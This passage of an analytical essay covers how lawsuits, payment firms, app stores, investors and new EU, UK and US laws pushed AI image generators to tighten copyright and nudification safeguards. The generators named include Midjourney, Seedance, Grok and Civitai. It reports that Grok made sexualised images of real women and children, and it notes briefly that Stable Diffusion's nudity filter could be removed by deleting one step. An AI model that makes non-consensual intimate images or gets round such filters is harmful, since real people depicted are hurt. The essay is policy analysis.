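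Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted images is fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. It also wants to show that the studios do the same. A judge ordered the studios to hand over information about their use of generative AI, but only where it led to pictures or videos for consumers. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to lift this limit, according to Syzov's *Midjourney* (2026). It also asked for every prompt the studios had tried on its service, including those that did not produce a copied character. Those prompts could show how easily Midjourney produces copies, because they would show how many attempts the studios needed to get one.

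The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition and said his clients didn't want to shut Midjourney down, only to stop it copying their films and shows. But the court allowed some questions about technological safeguards, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, so the case may reveal how the studios think a filter should work.

Midjourney is also trying to narrow the case. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' copyright infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Midjourney wants to benefit from that ruling, while the studios argue that it still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Winning on this point would weaken the claims about Midjourney's users but leave in place the claim that Midjourney itself makes the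 copies.

The court had combined the suits in November 2025 and told the parties to complete mediation by 19 August 2026, according to Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025). Two days before that deadline, they were still arguing over documents. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) reported that the judge questioned whether the limits on Midjourney's requests were too narrow, because the studios' own AI work might be relevant to the fair-use defence.

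After 14 months the studios had no ruling on whether Midjourney must filter their characters, whereas OpenAI had changed course in three days without a lawsuit. One likely reason is that OpenAI wanted deals with Hollywood, while Midjourney has less to gain from them because it earns its money from individual subscriptions. Midjourney may also depend more on fans who pay to generate images of these characters. If so, it would lose customers as soon as it added a filter, whereas a defeat in court is uncertain and years away.

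### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its Seedance 2.0 video model in February 2026. On 11 February, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, made from a two-line prompt. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of infringement on a massive scale. By 16 February, the company had promised to strengthen its safeguards, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026).

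That promise was vague, and Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. On 20 February, the MPA also sent ByteDance one, its first to a major AI company, and gave it a week to list the specific steps it had taken (Axios, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026). The dispute also covered a still-image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite. Two US senators called the promise a "delay tactic" and demanded that ByteDance shut Seedance 2.0 down.

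ByteDance didn't shut Seedance down, but in late March it announced much more specific limits for the model's release outside China through CapCut, its video-editing app. Seedance would not make videos from pictures or videos containing real faces, and CapCut would block copyrighted characters. The Next Web (2026) reported that an outside company had helped look for weaknesses.

In July, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro with further protections. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* cites research, reported by the trade publication Deadline, which found that Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood material. On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding covering both the video and image models. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, praised "meaningful guardrails", as quoted in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood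 Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). Both sides had reasons to present the agreement as a success, and neither said in its statement how often the filters fail. But the MPA's members would have little reason to praise filters that were obviously useless.

The studios got only part of what they wanted. They had asked ByteDance to stop training on their works and to block the resulting pictures and videos, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) explains that the agreement mainly concerns how people use the models and leaves the dispute over training unresolved. ByteDance agreed to the demand that was cheaper to meet, since it can add a filter to a finished model but would have to train a new model to exclude the studios' films.

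ByteDance's business abroad probably mattered more than its nationality. CapCut reports more than 400 million monthly users, and the detailed limits arrived with the international release. The senators' demands may also have worried ByteDance, in addition to pressure from the studios. The studios have made slower progress against MiniMax, another Chinese company, whose Hailuo AI program also draws their characters. More than 90 days after they sued, they still had not filed proof that MiniMax had received the lawsuit, and the judge threatened to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025). The case survived, and in May 2026 the court refused MiniMax's request to dismiss it.

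### A studio's style and a living artist's

OpenAI blocks its image generator from imitating the style of a named living artist but allows the style of a studio, a policy that seems to favour individuals over studios. Few people noticed the difference until March 2025, when users of the new generator in ChatGPT turned family photos into scenes that looked like Studio Ghibli films.

The rule depends on whose name the user types. It should have blocked requests for the style of Hayao Miyazaki, who was a living artist at the time. But users could get much the same picture by asking for the style of Studio Ghibli, which Miyazaki co-founded and where he directed many of the studio's best-known films.

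OpenAI could allow the studio's style because copyright law generally protects particular works and characters, not a general way of drawing. Ghibli could object to a copy of its character Totoro far more easily than to a picture of someone's dog with soft colours and large eyes. Illustrators don't own their styles under copyright law either, so OpenAI's rule for living artists seems to go beyond what the law requires.

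There are decent reasons to treat individual artists and studios differently. An illustrator who lives on commissions may lose work if anyone can generate a convincing imitation for free, but few people will skip a Ghibli film because they have a Ghibli-style portrait. A studio's style also comes from many people, so it is harder to say whose permission OpenAI would need. These reasons are weaker when people associate a studio with one director.

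The rule is also convenient for OpenAI. The company can use a list of names to block requests for individual artists' styles and lose few customers, whereas blocking Ghibli's style would have ended the most popular trend its image generator had ever produced. OpenAI adopted the rule for living artists before that trend, but the trend gave it a strong reason not to extend the rule. Cartoon Brew reported that Sora's opt-out plan covered visual styles as well as characters. Three days after launch, Altman promised owners control over characters but did not mention styles in his announcement.

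### Do companies guard copyright better than people?

Critics can make a good case that AI companies act faster for rights holders who are ready to sue. Altman offered studios new controls within three days of Sora's launch, while Microsoft made no visible fix in the almost eight weeks after Shane Jones first reported a weakness in its image tools. At X, safety staff repeatedly warned managers about sexual images before Grok's edits of real people became a scandal. Neither Microsoft nor X was facing a group of studios with registered works and lawyers ready to sue.

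The written rules, though, often protect people more strictly than copyrighted characters. At launch, Sora required consent from living people but let users copy characters unless the owner objected. ByteDance's limits for Seedance blocked both real faces and characters. The studios complain that Midjourney filtered nudity and violence but not their intellectual property. Microsoft blocked the prompts behind the fake nudes of Taylor Swift within hours, faster than OpenAI responded to Hollywood.

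The evidence better fits the claim that companies respond fastest to people who can cause them trouble. Cranston complained about the use of his face and voice, not copyright, and he had the backing of a union and talent agencies. An independent cartoonist who owns a copyright may wait as long for an answer as any other member of the public.

Companies can reply that characters are easier to protect than real people. Darth Vader looks much the same in every picture, so a studio can supply examples and a classifier can compare new images with them. But a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. If a woman uploads a beach photo of herself and asks for a smaller swimsuit, her request looks identical to one her former boyfriend makes with the same photo.

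The reply is partly right, but a picture doesn't show whether someone has permission to draw a character either. A filter can't tell a Disney employee from a fan, or reliably judge whether a drawing of Mickey Mouse is a parody. Companies therefore block the character for everyone and accept that they will refuse some legitimate requests. They can likewise refuse every request to undress someone in a photo. OpenAI, Google and Meta refused such requests when reporters tried them in January 2026, so the difficulty of detecting consent doesn't justify allowing nudification.

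Companies have a better excuse for allowing milder edits, because blocking every uploaded face, as ByteDance did with Seedance, would stop people from fixing their own wedding photos, which is one of the main things they want from an image editor. Sora's cameos offered a solution for video, because OpenAI could check whether a person had recorded permission. A similar system for still images would require everyone in a wedding photo to register before the couple could brighten it.

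## How payment firms, app stores, business customers and investors set limits

A payment firm can end its contract with an image service because the service has become too risky or embarrassing, even if no one has broken the law. An app store can likewise remove an app for violating the store's guidelines. The image service may then lose most of its income, or its easiest route to new users, within days and without a trial. A studio that wants a stricter filter, by contrast, has to show that it owns the character involved.

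These firms have so much power because they have much less at stake than the sites that depend on them. Suppose a site takes $10 million a year by card and its payment firm makes a 1% profit on that, or $100,000. The payment firm is better off dropping the site once it expects legal bills and bad press to cost it more than $100,000 a year. The site could then lose $10 million a year, a hundred times what the payment firm gives up.

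In the cost model, this threat raises *H*, the cost of a harmful image. But a payment firm is more likely to look at what kinds of content the site permits than to count how many fake nudes get past a filter. Banning a whole category could therefore save the site's income when a slightly stricter filter might not help at all.

### Civitai and the card processors

Civitai, the site where users had shared tens of thousands of altered models of celebrities, also lets people generate pictures. They pay with an on-site currency called Buzz, which many bought by card. Civitai also depended on other companies for funding and computing. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment in the site, and OctoML generated its pictures on Amazon's servers. OctoML executives had said that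 some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai and OctoML introduced new safeguards after 404 Media investigated.

Payment firms were slower to object. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe, a large payment processor, was profiting from non-consensual sexual images. It named Civitai as one of two sites that made it easy to create such images of anyone.

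In spring 2025, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions after a payment firm it did not name demanded changes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai restricted models of real people less severely, making them harder to find and stopping their makers from earning money from them.

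These concessions didn't satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai offered annual memberships to anyone who paid before the deadline, and promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again the next month. The processor then withdrew a day early, without warning.

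On 23 May, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. It told users that the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to complete the ban that week, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Civitai's ban on celebrity models is some of the clearest evidence that outside pressure changed an image service's rules. Civitai named the pressure, gave the deadline and acted within days of losing its income from cards. It had a reason to exaggerate, since blaming a payment firm might make users less angry with Civitai. But the processor did leave, and Civitai had kept the models despite repeated press criticism. Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new rules in the United States and Europe. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a new law increases the risk to both a site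 and its payment firm.

Many users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions on celebrities in July 2025, also under pressure from payment processors. A site that takes in banned models can face the same pressure, because a few companies handle most online payments. Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models, was in a stronger position. It is worth billions of dollars and is popular with AI developers of all kinds, so it probably depends much less on people who want pictures of celebrities.

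The ban doesn't seem to have restored ordinary card payments for Civitai's adult content. Civitai (2025) relaunched Civitai Green in October as a separate site for non-sexual content, with its own currency and card payments, while the main site would stay "freedom-first". Civitai advertised "traditional payment options" as a feature of the new site, which suggests that the main site still lacked them five months after the ban. If so, the payment firms objected to more than fake nudes of real people, and Civitai responded by splitting its business according to what they would accept.

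### Apple's threat to remove Grok

Payment firms can cut off a service's income, and app stores can cut off its supply of new users. In January 2026, as Grok was editing photos of women and children into sexualised images, Democratic US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. The senators had no power to order the removal, but their request could make it awkward for the companies to refuse.

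The senators noted that the stores' own policies prohibit such content. Apple and Google also defend their stores, including in court, as safer than direct app downloads, and leaving Grok available would undermine that defence, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. The senators contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, the companies had removed apps that let users report immigration enforcement.

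Apple said little in public, but in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April, it described a dispute with Musk's companies that had started in January. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines. Apple then reviewed the developers' new versions and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. xAI made more changes, and Apple accepted its second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

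Apple kept both apps in its store because it judged that each had eventually done enough. Its demands are hard to match to particular changes in Grok, because xAI was altering its filters repeatedly at the time and governments and journalists were pressing the company too. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes the changes as confusing and some of them as easy to bypass. Apple rejected one version and accepted a later one, which suggests that it obtained something. But the account of these decisions comes from Apple, which was answering senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

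Apple's review is also poorly suited to checking an image generator. Grok's filters run mostly on xAI's computers, so xAI can loosen them after Apple approves the app, without submitting a new version. Apple has no control over Grok's website. To enforce its guidelines properly, Apple would have to keep testing Grok with the kinds of requests abusers make.

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a less flattering explanation for Apple's patience, which is that app stores go easy on rich companies with large audiences. Grok was climbing Apple's download rankings in the same month that Apple was threatening to remove it. On the other hand, a threat can achieve more than a removal. People who already have an app can usually keep using it after it leaves the store, and its developer then has less to lose by ignoring Apple. The suspicion would be easier to assess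 if Apple published how long it gives small developers to correct the same violation.

### Private power and lawful content

Critics argue that payment firms suppress lawful sexual content and answer to nobody. 404 Media writes in *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* that the big payment companies have long discriminated against sex work and have recently been forcing more change, including at the games store Itch.io. It distinguishes these actions from the companies' pressure on Civitai, where people used the site's models to cause real harm.

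Stripe's record supports the critics. It refused to work with the adult industry while profiting from non-consensual AI images, which have obvious victims, such as a classmate shown in a fake nude. It later dropped WishTender, a wishlist service popular with dominatrixes, although a dominatrix who accepts gifts from willing adults harms nobody. WishTender blamed an "unexpected policy change". 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* checked old versions of Stripe's terms and found a likely reason, which was that the company had added "fetish services" to its banned categories in January 2024.

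Civitai set the same odd priorities in its first concessions in 2025. It banned diaper-fetish pictures outright, even those of invented adults, but kept the models that imitated real women. It is unclear how closely Civitai was following the payment processor's instructions. Still, a firm that wants to avoid embarrassment will care about how disgusting a picture looks as well as whether it hurts anyone, and the most disgusting pictures are often not the most harmful.

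A company that loses its payment firm also has little chance to defend itself. A court, by contrast, has to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing party can usually appeal. Civitai's payment processor left before the date it had given. Users who had made lawful pictures of invented people had no say in the decision, although they also could no longer pay by card.

Defenders of this private pressure can reply that it works faster than the law, which matters to a person whose fake nude is spreading. Apple was rejecting versions of Grok in January 2026, but Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November, ten months after the uproar began (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

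That comparison is a little unfair to governments, because a lawsuit takes more preparation than a warning from Apple. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into Grok in February. The payment firms were also slow to notice a problem at Civitai, where users had been downloading AI models of celebrities since November 2022, and moved fast only once they had decided to act.

The reply is strongest when a picture harms an identifiable person and the law is slow. It doesn't justify banning pictures of invented adults, since delay harms no victim there. Payment firms could be fairer and still act almost as quickly if they published the rules they apply to AI images, told a site which content breaks them, and let it appeal. They could also demand action on non-consensual imagery first, whereas in Civitai's case the ban on AI models of real people came last.

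### Indemnities and adjustable filters

Business customers can apply milder pressure by buying from someone else. An advertising agency, for example, worries that an AI picture in its campaign will resemble someone else's work and get the agency sued. Many AI companies therefore offer an *indemnity*, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs if a third party sues.

An indemnity can encourage both the AI company and its customers to be stricter. The company pays for some of its customers' mistakes, which raises its *H*, and it can make the indemnity conditional on customers using its safeguards. The commitment Microsoft announced for its paid AI products in 2023 covered copyright claims only if the customer had used the built-in filters. A customer who got around the filters could lose this protection even if Microsoft had not forbidden the picture.

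Adobe built its Firefly image generator around the same worry. It launched Firefly in 2023 as "commercially safe", having trained it mainly on licensed pictures from its own stock library and on works whose copyright had expired. Much of the safeguard is therefore in the training data. Adobe also offered indemnities to some business customers. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney.

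"Commercially safe" mostly means safe for the customer. An agency needs protection from a studio's legal claims much more often than it needs a filter against nudification, which its staff are unlikely to attempt. Companies that offer indemnities therefore have a good reason to block famous characters and a weaker one to protect private people in photos.

It is also hard to tell how much these promises cost. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, told investors in its stock market listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it may indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. It said that past payments had not been significant and that it had set aside nothing for future ones. SpaceX's customers include people who buy rocket launches and internet access, so this is weak evidence about images in particular. But if indemnities rarely lead to payments,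 they will add little to *H* in practice.

Other customers want fewer refusals. A horror-game studio needs pictures of wounds, while an app for young children must avoid them. If a wrongful refusal costs the studio 50 cents and an unwanted gory image costs it $2, then under the cost model it should block requests with more than a 20% chance of producing such an image. If the figures for the children's app are 5 cents and $50, its threshold should be 0.1%. A single setting would serve at least one of them badly, so it makes sense to sell both settings.

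Several companies already offer more than one level of strictness, for different reasons:

| Company | Stricter option | Looser option | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Standard filtering in its API | "Low" filtering in its API | The developer |
| Google | Pictures of adults only, or of no people | Pictures that include children | The developer, but Google may require approval |
| Alibaba | Hosted image editor | Downloadable version of the editor | Whoever runs the model |
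| Civitai | Civitai Green | The main site | The user, within what payment firms accept |

A developer who chooses OpenAI's "low" setting must still follow the usage policy. This arrangement works well for gore in a horror game, where the studio and its players bear most of the consequences. It works badly for edits to photos of real people, because a developer who sells "clothes swapping" may want the looser setting for the very reason that it allows images that harm people who are not its customers. A provider can avoid this by letting developers adjust the filters for fictional violence but not those for sexual images of real people.

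### What SpaceX told its investors

Investors can in theory press a company to avoid expensive risks, and a company that sells shares to the public has to describe those risks. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, warned in the 1 June version of its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and similar features carried "heightened risks, including reputational harm" and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It added that new laws could force it to restrict or discontinue such modes, and that breaking app-store rules could get its apps removed. Apple had already threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

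The warning is weak evidence that investors changed anything. Companies list risks in a prospectus because the law requires it, as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* notes. Doing so also protects them if shareholders later complain that they weren't told. SpaceX disclosed the risk but kept "Spicy" mode, which it still described as one of its products.

Investors who disliked the mode could do little except decline to buy the shares. SpaceX planned to give some shares ten votes each, and told investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes. At OpenAI, investors' objections reportedly helped to stop the adult chatbot. OpenAI needed those investors' goodwill and had not yet launched the chatbot, whereas SpaceX would have had to remove a feature that people were already using.

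The prospectus is more useful for working out what Grok's images might cost. SpaceX had reserved $530 million at the end of 2025 for legal losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. Press reports linked this sum to Grok, but it covers much more than that. Among the disputes that SpaceX describes are:

- a €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed over X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data
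- a patent case over Twitter's old video products, in which a jury awarded $105 million and the court added $67 million in interest
- claims by music publishers and by Dutch privacy groups
- lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images, including two proposed class actions and a case brought by the city of Baltimore

SpaceX does not divide the reserve among these disputes. The fine is about $140 million, and the patent award with interest is $172 million. If the reserve covered both in full, about $218 million would be left for everything else.

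Grok's share may be smaller still. The first Grok lawsuit dates from 23 January 2026, after the date of the reserve. A company can sometimes reserve money for a later claim if the events behind it have already happened, but most of the surge in Grok images came in January. The reserve fell to $399 million by the end of March, although plaintiffs filed two more Grok lawsuits that month. In August, SpaceX reported $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists content moderation, privacy and patent disputes alongside the Grok images.

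The earlier figure of $177 per sexualised image was based on the whole $530 million, so it probably greatly overstates what SpaceX had set aside for these images. Their eventual cost could still be higher than that figure. SpaceX told investors that it could not estimate its possible losses in some disputes, which may include the Grok cases.

SpaceX's revenue figures are mixed evidence of what the scandal cost the company. In the first three months of 2026, advertising revenue from its AI and social media business fell 23% from a year earlier to $343 million, while revenue from AI services and infrastructure rose 67% to $475 million. Advertisers may have left because of the images, but they had other reasons to leave X, and the growth in AI revenue includes services unrelated to images. An investor who looked only at these figures could easily conclude that Grok's looser safeguards helped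 the business more than they hurt it.

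## What laws, regulators and courts have changed

In June 2026, SpaceX warned investors that new laws could force it to restrict features like Grok's "Spicy" mode. On 2 December 2026, such a law began to apply in the European Union. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and requires general-purpose image generators to have safeguards against both. Earlier laws mostly dealt with the person who shared a picture or the website that hosted it, but under the EU's ban a company can break the law just by setting its filters too loosely.

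### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that the EU considers too harmful to allow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two:

- offering or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent
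- offering or using an AI system that generates or manipulates CSAM, unless a defence in national law applies

The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CSAM ban also covers fictional children, according to *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, explains that the defence can cover criminal investigations and authorised testing. Developers need the defence because the most direct way to check a CSAM filter is to try to make the system produce CSAM, but it protects them only where national law provides it.

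The ban on intimate images covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partial nudity that leaves those parts hidden, so a generator could still put an adult in a bikini, as Grok often did, even if the person never agreed. Privacy law might still apply.

The ban also excludes cartoons and edits that don't make an existing nude picture more revealing, such as changes to its background or brightness. When Yang and colleagues asked Google's and OpenAI's image editors to make similarly neutral changes to harmful images, the editors made most of them. The ban would not require the companies to block such edits to nude pictures of adults.

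Before the ban, the AI Act largely left companies to decide how to handle non-consensual intimate imagery. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the relevant duties applied only to image generators based on the most powerful general-purpose models. Even the companies covered by those duties could choose whether to include such imagery among the risks they assessed. xAI's low rating of the risk from sexualised deepfakes shows the danger of leaving that decision to companies alone.

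### When an ordinary image generator breaks the ban

An app designed to undress people in photos is illegal because of its purpose, unless it has a reliable way to collect their consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have many other purposes, so the law sets further conditions for them. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text, which comes down to three questions:

1. Is it reasonably foreseeable that the system will produce the forbidden images?
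2. Can users get them repeatedly, without significant technical changes to the system?
3. Does the provider lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the images, and that correct misuse once someone has noticed or reported it?

The ban applies only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so a single anomalous picture is not enough. It would probably have applied to Grok in January 2026, because testers could still obtain full nudity after xAI announced new limits, and rivals' safeguards blocked requests that Grok carried out.

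The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, the best official guide to what counts as "adequate" is in the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain what the lawmakers intended. They list almost every safeguard a generator can have, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished images, and detecting abuse. A company doesn't need all of these for its safeguards to be adequate, as long as they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden images, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

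Because the test refers to the "state of the art", a rival with better filters raises the standard that every other company has to meet. A company can no longer defend a weak filter by pointing to the cost if its competitors already use a good one. The word "demonstrably" means that a company also needs test results to show that its filters work. xAI could not tell the Canadian regulator how many harmful deepfakes its app and website had produced.

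The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two amounts applies. The owner of a nudification app with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. The owner might consider that a cost of doing business, but authorities can also order a system off the market.

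For a large service, the risk of a fine this size can outweigh the cost of losing customers to a rival with looser safeguards. In the earlier example of a million requests, doubling the cost of a wrongful refusal to 10 cents made the strict setting $960 more expensive than the loose one. For a service with a billion requests a year, the difference would be $960,000. The strict setting would still be worth the money if it made a €35 million fine three percentage points less likely.

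### Who enforces the ban, and against whom

National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission's AI Office. The July regulation acknowledges that countries have been late in setting up their authorities. The delay probably matters little for the best-known generators, because the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model behind them. It matters more for small nudification apps built on someone else's model, which national authorities supervise. In a country without a working authority, a victim can still go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The victim would first have to find out who owns the app.

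Much of the harm also seems to occur on small sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They could confirm less than this broad wording suggests. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Some of the other results were only search-engine traces of images that may never have existed.

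The gateway sites are still a good reason to look beyond the companies that make generators. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites, and want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The Commission has started with distribution. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what these companies do to prevent it. Apple decided largely by itself how hard to press xAI in January 2026, and it now has to explain such decisions to a regulator.

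The 2 December deadline also applies to labels. From then, companies whose generators were already on the EU market in August must mark their pictures as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. OpenAI was already marking its pictures voluntarily. The duty should make more pictures traceable to their generators, but it won't stop anyone from making a fake nude.

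### Open-weight models and private users

The AI Act exempts open-source systems from some of its rules, but not from Article 5. According to the recitals, though, the corrective measures a provider must take when users get around a safeguard need only be reasonable for its system and the way it was released. Stability AI cannot take back millions of copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the law is unlikely to require that.

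It is much less clear what counts as a "significant technical modification". Early users of Stable Diffusion could remove its nudity filter by deleting one step from the program. If a regulator considers that a minor change, developers can't rely on a filter that users can remove and would have to build the safeguard into the model itself, as Black Forest Labs says it does. If the regulator considers the change significant, supplying a filter may be enough. Either way, the version of Alibaba's Qwen editor that Yang and colleagues downloaded would be hard to defend, because it blocked none of their requests and they had not altered it.

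Alexandersson doubts that the ban clearly covers someone who shares only a model's weights, because the law applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until someone builds a program around it. He is more confident that people who fine-tune a model to undress others, or train a LoRA to do so, become providers of a forbidden system, and that uploading the files where people in the EU can get them is illegal. If he is right, sites that host altered models will have to check what each one is for, and Hugging Face will have a stronger legal reason to search for models like the 5,000 that users re-uploaded there after Civitai banned them.

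The ban probably does not cover all individual users, although Alexandersson and Stanciuc both write that it extends to them. The duties on users apply to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore fall under national criminal law, which Alexandersson expects prosecutors to rely on in such cases. In June, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on criminal rules that would cover AI-generated CSAM and systems designed to produce it, but INHOPE notes that the EU still has to formally adopt these rules.

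### Regulators against X and xAI

When Grok's pictures spread in January 2026, governments had to use existing laws. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

The two Asian governments could act fastest because blocking a service takes an order to internet providers, not months of collecting evidence. But a block is crude, since it also stops every harmless use of Grok, and some people get around it with VPNs. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on the condition that X kept its promises. Neither government had a practical way to inspect Grok's filters, yet each gave up its strongest means of pressure in return for assurances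 that xAI could quietly weaken later.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which requires services to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content and to take steps to reduce it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It welcomed the limits that X announced on 14 January but said its investigation would continue.

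However, the Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. @Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, so the Act applied. It may not cover a stand-alone chatbot that makes a fake nude in a private conversation. Ofcom therefore investigated X but not xAI's separate Grok app. In February, the UK government promised to bring all AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

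Safeguards on Grok's app and website remained looser than those on X. This gap in the law could explain the difference, but xAI may simply have been responding to publicity, which mostly concerned X. The promised change to the law could help show which explanation is better. If xAI tightens the private app's safeguards in the UK once the rules cover it, but not elsewhere, publicity will be a poor explanation.

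Data protection regulators can avoid the gap, because they regulate what a company does with someone's photo, whether or not it publishes the result. Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, could investigate xAI as well as X. Ireland's inquiry into Grok also relies on data protection law.

In the EU, the DSA case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Since December 2026, the Commission can also apply the nudification ban to a generator built into a very large platform like X. The July regulation makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the starting point, but officials can use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which X has little reason to do. They must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

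### The UK's new offences

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The definition of an intimate image is wider than the EU's because it includes pictures in which only underwear covers the person's intimate parts. The UK government has also moved to outlaw tools designed for nudification through its Crime and Policing Bill.

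Making it an offence to create an image deters people who think about the law before they type a request. Many teenagers won't do that, and the police can't see what happens in a private chat unless someone reports it. The ban on tools targets suppliers instead. But a ban on tools *designed* for nudification is easy to apply to an app called "Undress" and hard to apply to Grok, which people also use to fix family photos. EU lawmakers dealt with this by adding their test for general-purpose systems.

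The UK also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline, which Shultz and colleagues consider a weakness. But a deadline helps only after someone has found the image, and two days is long enough for some victims' whole school to see it.

### Removal duties and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has a similar deadline under the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The FTC enforces this duty. The Act also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images.

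The Act covers publication, so it does little to make image generators refuse requests. X must take down a fake nude that a user posts, but the Act doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making one in a private chat. The removal duty could even make a company less careful about its filters, if managers believe fast removal solves the problem. But each picture Grok posts on X could lead to a removal request, and a filter may cost less than the staff needed to handle those requests.

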